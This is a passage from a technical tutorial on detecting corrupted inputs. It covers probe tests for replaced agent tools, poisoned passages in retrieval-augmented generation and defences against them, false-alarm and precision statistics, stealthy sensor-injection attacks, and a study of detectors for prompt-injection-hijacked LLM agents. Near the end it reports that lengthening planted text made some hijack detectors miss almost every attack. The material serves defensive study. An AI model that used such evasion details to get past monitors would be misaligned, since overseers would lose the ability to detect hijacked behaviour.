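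The method compares each tool only with its own record, so it doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need probes that trigger the changed behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested it on ten tools that had each been replaced with an altered version. For eight of them, a test for exact equality accepted the replacement in 15% of trials with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64 or more. No probe in the bank triggered the change in the other two, so they passed however many probes the operator sent. The test never rejected a genuine tool.

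Small changes are harder to detect. With 512 probes and a single candidate, the formula behind the guarantee gives a rejection threshold of about 0.06 for the average score. A tool that changes one answer in twenty stays below this threshold, and in a separate test such changes went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

Chen and colleagues also put the detector in front of an agent working on 16 tasks. Without it, replaced tools gave false values in 93 of 1,476 calls and affected 15 tasks. With it, they gave false values in 20 of 1,159 calls and affected 9 tasks, all because of the two tools whose changes the probes missed. The benchmark's success score was 100% in every case, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the false values.

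A tool's behaviour can change without an attack. In repeated tests over eleven weeks, seven of 59 real tools changed their responses even though their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with legitimately new content, and three others changed after reinstallation because a software library they depended on had changed. None of the seven showed signs of malice, but the operator would have had to inspect each one and record new responses. The method also can't detect a tool that answers correctly while copying the user's messages elsewhere. If a tool is already corrupted when its responses are first recorded, the method treats the corrupted responses as normal. The probes also need to be kept secret, because a false tool that recognises them can answer them correctly.

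### Retrieved passages

Agents that search documents before answering treat each retrieved passage much like a tool's report. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how easily false passages mislead a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fact-checking questions. The share of answers scored as fooled was 0.4% with no corrupted passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. The 0.4% comes from control runs in which the model adopted no false claim. The intended number of corrupted passages did not always match the actual number. In an earlier version of the experiment, the baseline reported as clean contained one corrupted passage, and one corruption method, when set to alter three passages, altered all three only 6% of the time.

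A single passage can do so much damage partly because the model reads all the passages together. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a defence called RobustRAG, which asks the model to answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Each false passage can then change only one answer, which makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the answers are combined by a simple vote, and seven out of eight are correct. If an attacker replaces two of the passages that gave correct answers, the correct answer still wins five to three, but replacing three produces a tie. The vote is therefore certified against two replaced passages. In general, the number of replaced passages must be less than half of the correct answer's lead, for the same reason that at most four corrupted thermometers can be identified among ten.

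*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for passages whose answers don't contradict one another, much like the search for the largest consistent subset of sensors. A language model judges each pair of answers. The proof assumes that the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest passages with probability at most ε₁, and misses one between an honest and a malicious passage with probability at most ε₂. It assumes nothing about pairs of malicious passages, which may support each other perfectly. If both error rates and the number of malicious passages are small enough, the chance of selecting a malicious passage approaches zero as the number of retrieved passages grows. With few passages, however, even small error rates matter. For example, if ε₁ is 1% and errors are independent, eight honest passages contain at least one false contradiction about 25% of the time.

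These methods protect the answer without raising an alarm, as a trimmed mean does for thermometers, and their guarantees hold only if the attack stays within a set limit. The default experiment in *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also has a provable guarantee, retrieves eight passages and poisons one of them (20%, rounded down). The method samples subsets of three passages. With one poisoned passage, 35 of the 56 possible subsets are clean. With two, only 20 are, so a rule that relied on most subsets being clean would fail.

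ReliabilityRAG justifies its limit by arguing that it is difficult to push many malicious pages to the top of a search engine's results. This is reasonable if the attacker can only publish web pages, but an attacker who can edit the search index can replace all eight passages at once.

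## Testing the detector against an informed attacker

A detector can fail even if its mathematics is right, because its noise model, clean recordings or assumed limit on the attack may be wrong. The operator should first test the finished detector on clean data to learn how often it raises false alarms, then on many kinds of artificial corruption to learn what it detects. Finally, someone who knows how the detector works should design attacks against it, to show how much damage can go unnoticed.

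### Counting false alarms

The clean data for this step must be separate from the data used to set the threshold. They should also include harmless but unusual events, such as a cold snap or a sensor restart, because these are likely to cause false alarms in use.

Suppose the detector raises no alarm in 300 independent clean windows. If the false-alarm probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1%. With no alarms, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of windows. An operator who tests once a minute and wants at most one false alarm a year would need about three years of clean data without an alarm to confirm that rate this way.

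Overlapping windows provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones. If each window covers ten minutes and a new one starts every minute, 300 windows contain only about 30 separate stretches of data, and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

### How many alarms are right

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm probability is low. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains an attack, and the detector has a detection probability of 95% and a false-alarm probability of 5%. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are correct.

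If π is the share of windows with an attack, P_D the detection probability and P_F the false-alarm probability, then

share of alarms that are right = πP_D / (πP_D + (1 − π)P_F)

The detector's *precision* is the share of its alarms that come from real attacks. Detecting every attack would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The operator could also wait for alarms in three successive windows. If the noise is independent between windows and the attack lasts through all three, about 87% of these triple alarms come from real attacks, but the detector then misses shorter attacks.

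### Varying the corruptions

The operator can create test attacks by adding known corruptions to clean recordings. If the readings control the system, the operator needs a simulator, because false readings would have changed what the system did next. The tests should vary which components are corrupted, how many, by how much and in what pattern over time. The corrupted components should include those that are hardest to check against the others.

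The results need a separate line for each number of corrupted components. The chi-square test's detection rate for a 3-degree rise is 93% with four or six thermometers raised, but only 5% with all ten. The average over one, four, six, nine and ten raised is 57%, which hides that the test is useless when all ten are raised. Each line also needs enough trials to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the detector catches 95 of 100 test attacks, its true detection probability could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

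### Detection against damage

Researchers usually compare detectors by plotting detection probability against false-alarm probability for a fixed attack. An attacker, however, cares about the tradeoff between doing damage and being detected. Kosut and co-authors, whose comparison of tests on a power grid appeared in an earlier section, therefore defined the *attacker operating characteristic*, which fixes the false-alarm probability and plots detection probability against the damage to the estimate, measured as mean squared error. At each level of damage, the detector with the higher curve is better.

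To draw the curve, the tester needs the attack that is hardest to detect at each level of damage. This attack is difficult to compute exactly for most tests, so Kosut and co-authors instead looked for the corruption of the attacker's meters that leaves the smallest squared residual, ‖Pa‖², among those that cause a given error in the estimate. For a fixed set of meters, this is a standard eigenvalue problem. If the attacker controls enough meters for an unobservable attack, the minimum is zero and the method finds that attack.

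An attacker who knows the detector does best to spread the corruption equally across the thermometers they control. Suppose they control four and want to raise the mean by 1 degree, so the corruptions must add up to 10 degrees. Putting all 10 degrees on one thermometer leaves a visible squared size of 90, which the chi-square test almost never misses. Adding 2.5 degrees to each of the four leaves only 15, which the test misses 22% of the time.

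In general, if the attacker controls s thermometers and shifts the mean by D degrees, the smallest visible squared size is 10D²(10 − s)/s. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, the chi-square test then has these detection probabilities:

| Thermometers controlled | Mean off by 0.3 degrees | Off by 0.5 degrees | Off by 1 degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 20% | 56% | Over 99% |
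| 4 | 10% | 21% | 78% |
| 6 | 7% | 11% | 38% |
| 9 | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each row of the table is one attacker operating characteristic. An attacker who accepts a 50% chance of detection can shift the mean by about 0.3 degrees by corrupting one thermometer, 0.8 with four and 2.8 with nine. For an operator who can tolerate an error of half a degree, this test therefore protects well against one corrupted thermometer and poorly against four.

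Which components an attacker corrupts can matter more than how many. In the earlier example with eight ordinary sensors and two that are ten times as sensitive, an attacker who corrupts the two sensitive ones can shift the estimate by 1 degree while leaving a visible squared size of 8.3, which the chi-square test detects about 47% of the time. To cause the same shift through two ordinary sensors, the attacker would have to leave a visible squared size of about 21,000.

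Each detector also needs its own curve. An attacker best evades the chi-square test by minimizing the squared residual, but a test for a few corruptions also responds to how the residual is distributed. Reusing an old attack can make a new detector look better than it is, as the edge attack did for Fang and colleagues' extended version.

### Attackers who add noise

The attacks so far push the estimate in a chosen direction. A different line of research studies an attacker who adds random noise, so that the readings reveal less about the state whatever the operator uses them for. In Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, the attacker minimises

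I(state; readings) + λ × D(attacked readings ‖ clean readings)

The *mutual information* I measures how much the readings reveal about the state. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D measures how far the distribution of attacked readings is from the clean one. When D is small, even the likelihood ratio test distinguishes the two poorly. The weight λ ≥ 1 sets how much the attacker values staying hidden.

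The paper solves the problem exactly for one corrupted sensor. Let σ² be the noise variance and u the variance of the error when predicting that sensor's reading from all the others. The attacker should then add Gaussian noise with variance

v = ½(√(σ⁴ + 4u(u − σ²)/λ) − σ²)

The better the other sensors predict the reading, the closer u is to σ² and the less noise the attacker can add. Suppose the room temperature has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and each thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree.

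| Weight on staying hidden, λ | Noise added to a lone thermometer | Noise added to one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 degrees | 0.24 degrees |
| 30 | 1.1 degrees | 0.06 degrees |

With λ = 30, the lone thermometer's total variance rises by only 13%, and the operator would need more than 1,000 independent readings to detect the increase reliably. If the operator can check that thermometer against nine others, the same attacker can do almost nothing.

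Finding the best set of several sensors to corrupt again requires a search over combinations, so Ye and colleagues add one sensor at a time. They simulated the attack on a standard 30-bus grid, with 20,000 sets of readings. As the number of corrupted sensors grew, the information in the readings fell steadily, but the detection probability jumped at a critical number. Raising λ from 2 to 30 made small attacks harder to detect, but the jump occurred at the same number of sensors. Averaging the results over the number of corrupted sensors would have hidden the jump.

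The position of that jump should be treated with some caution, though, because the simulations fixed the threshold on the likelihood ratio instead of the false-alarm probability, and the trend in the false-alarm probability changed at the same point. The operator's test also uses the distribution of the attack, which a real operator wouldn't know.

A later paper, *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022), tests whether coordination helps the attacker by comparing independent noise on each sensor with noise correlated between sensors. On the 9-bus and 14-bus grids, correlated noise on the same number of sensors destroyed more information and was less likely to be detected. Each additional sensor also improved the correlated attack, though by less each time. With independent noise, the number of sensors made little difference to the attacker's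 combined score. An attacker with few sensors had to cause less disruption to stay hidden. The size of the grid did not determine how vulnerable it was.

Both versions require the attacker to know H, the noise variance and the covariance of the state, but not the current readings. As with framing attacks, an attacker could estimate much of this information from recorded measurements.

### Many attackers, and attacks on a moving system

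*Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which each attacker controls one sensor and chooses how much independent noise to add. In the first version, attackers consider both the information lost and the risk of detection across the whole system. The other two versions each change one of these measures, so that attackers consider either the information lost or the risk of detection at their own sensor alone. Each version has exactly one equilibrium, which the attackers reach by taking turns adjusting their noise.

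In simulations on the 9-bus grid, the attackers each added noise in turn. The combined noise made the attack too conspicuous, so they reduced it in the next round. Although the attack is called decentralised, every attacker must know the noise variance, the covariance of the state, H and how much noise the others chose. The attackers also corrupt every measurement. The results therefore don't describe a sparse attack, but they do give a reason to test the readings jointly, because an attacker who considers only the risk at one sensor may ignore how its reading compares with the others.

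*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) studies attacks on a continuously changing system steered by a controller. The attacker knows the system's equations and the controller's objective, and can disturb both the system and its sensors. The attack maximises the controller's cost minus a penalty for detectability, which is measured by the log-likelihood of the controller's prediction errors. The attack can be fixed in advance or adaptive. The adaptive version changes the disturbance to the system as readings arrive, but its sensor corruption is still planned in advance.

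In 25,000 simulated runs of a one-dimensional system that the controller tries to keep near zero, the optimised attacks noticeably moved the true state, while the controller's estimate of it barely changed. These attacks degraded the controller's performance more than random noise or a sine wave did, and were harder to detect. The adaptive attack did the most damage. A detector tested only against random noise and sine waves may therefore be much weaker than its test results suggest.

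In a further simulation, the controller learned the whole previous attack after each round and adjusted to it, and the attacker then designed a new one. Both the size of the attacks and the controller's cost kept rising, so passing one round of adversarial testing doesn't prove lasting safety. Zhou and Hu leave attacks on generalised likelihood ratio tests to future work. Their attacker also changes the real system, so the damage figures don't apply to an attacker who can only falsify readings.

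### What detectors of hijacked agents can teach

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests how such problems appear in practice, but for a different detection task. It studies language-model agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The detectors use a record of the agent's tool calls to classify whether the agent has been hijacked, not whether a tool's answer is false. A corrupted tool can return a wrong number while the agent behaves normally, and an uncorrupted email tool can deliver a message containing planted instructions.

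Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test examples. None of the evaluations varied that share, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated how detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector, a logistic regression that used tool names and general features such as the number of calls, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. If 2% of sessions contained a hijack, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or about one true alarm for every 12 false ones.

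Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depended as much on the kind of clean data as on the share of attacks. If all the clean sessions were ordinary, 11.7% of the alarms would be right, compared with 3.9% if they were all harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure should therefore come with a description of the clean data.

The paper also hid tool names during testing to imitate tools that the detector had never seen, with the threshold still fixed on the training data:

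| Detector | Area under the curve, all tools known | No tools known | False alarms, all tools known | No tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Logistic regression with tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| The same network, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

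Of the first three detectors, the one that did best with familiar tools did worst with unfamiliar ones. Its network had an input for unfamiliar tools, but no training example used it, so the input's effect on the score was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this. The ranking began to change when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, so an operator could run into the problem well before replacing every tool.

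Moving to another benchmark was even harder. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs, with areas under the curve between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, but much of that success came from superficial clues. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the clean ones, so a detector could score well by recognising those phrases.

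AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that was not trained on either benchmark, worked on AgentDojo. It prompts a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Its area under the curve was 0.93 with both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If 2% of sessions contained a hijack, about 10% of the alarms would be correct with Llama and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift, only 5% of the alarms would be correct with Claude. The AgentDojo result may be optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on that benchmark.

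The study did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, but one experiment shows how much such an attacker might gain. When the planted text was 1,200 characters longer, the logistic regression detected 3% of hijacks, down from 77%, and the neural network detected 0%, down from 68%. Both relied on the length of tool outputs, which the attacker can change. Abbasi and colleagues measured only the detectors' scores, so the longer text might also have made the hijacks less successful.

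The precision formula applies unchanged to corrupted tools, but the numbers above do not. The same methods also apply: stating what the clean data contain, testing with tools missing from the training data, keeping the threshold fixed when moving to new data, and altering any feature that the attacker can control. Those features could include an answer's length, format or stated confidence.

### Signs of failure in use

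After deployment, the operator rarely knows which windows contain attacks. Some failures still leave signs:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Far more alarms than the threshold allows, with no attack found | The noise is larger, more correlated or less Gaussian than assumed |
| Far fewer alarms than expected (a 5% test stays silent for 100 independent windows only 0.6% of the time) | The operator overestimated the noise, or set the threshold on data that already contained an attack |
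| Readings that agree too closely, such as a chi-square total for ten thermometers that is often below 3.3 | Several components share a source, or someone is copying or inventing readings |
| A jump in alarms after adding a tool or updating software | The detector is receiving inputs that its clean training data didn't cover |
| Good test results, but almost every alarm is false | Attacks are much rarer than in the test data, or harmless unusual events are more common |
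| After each removal, suspicion moves to another component | The attacker controls more components than the attack limit allows, or is shifting the blame |
| No alarms, but the estimate moves away from a trusted measurement | An unobservable attack, or slow drift in a detector that learns from readings it has accepted |
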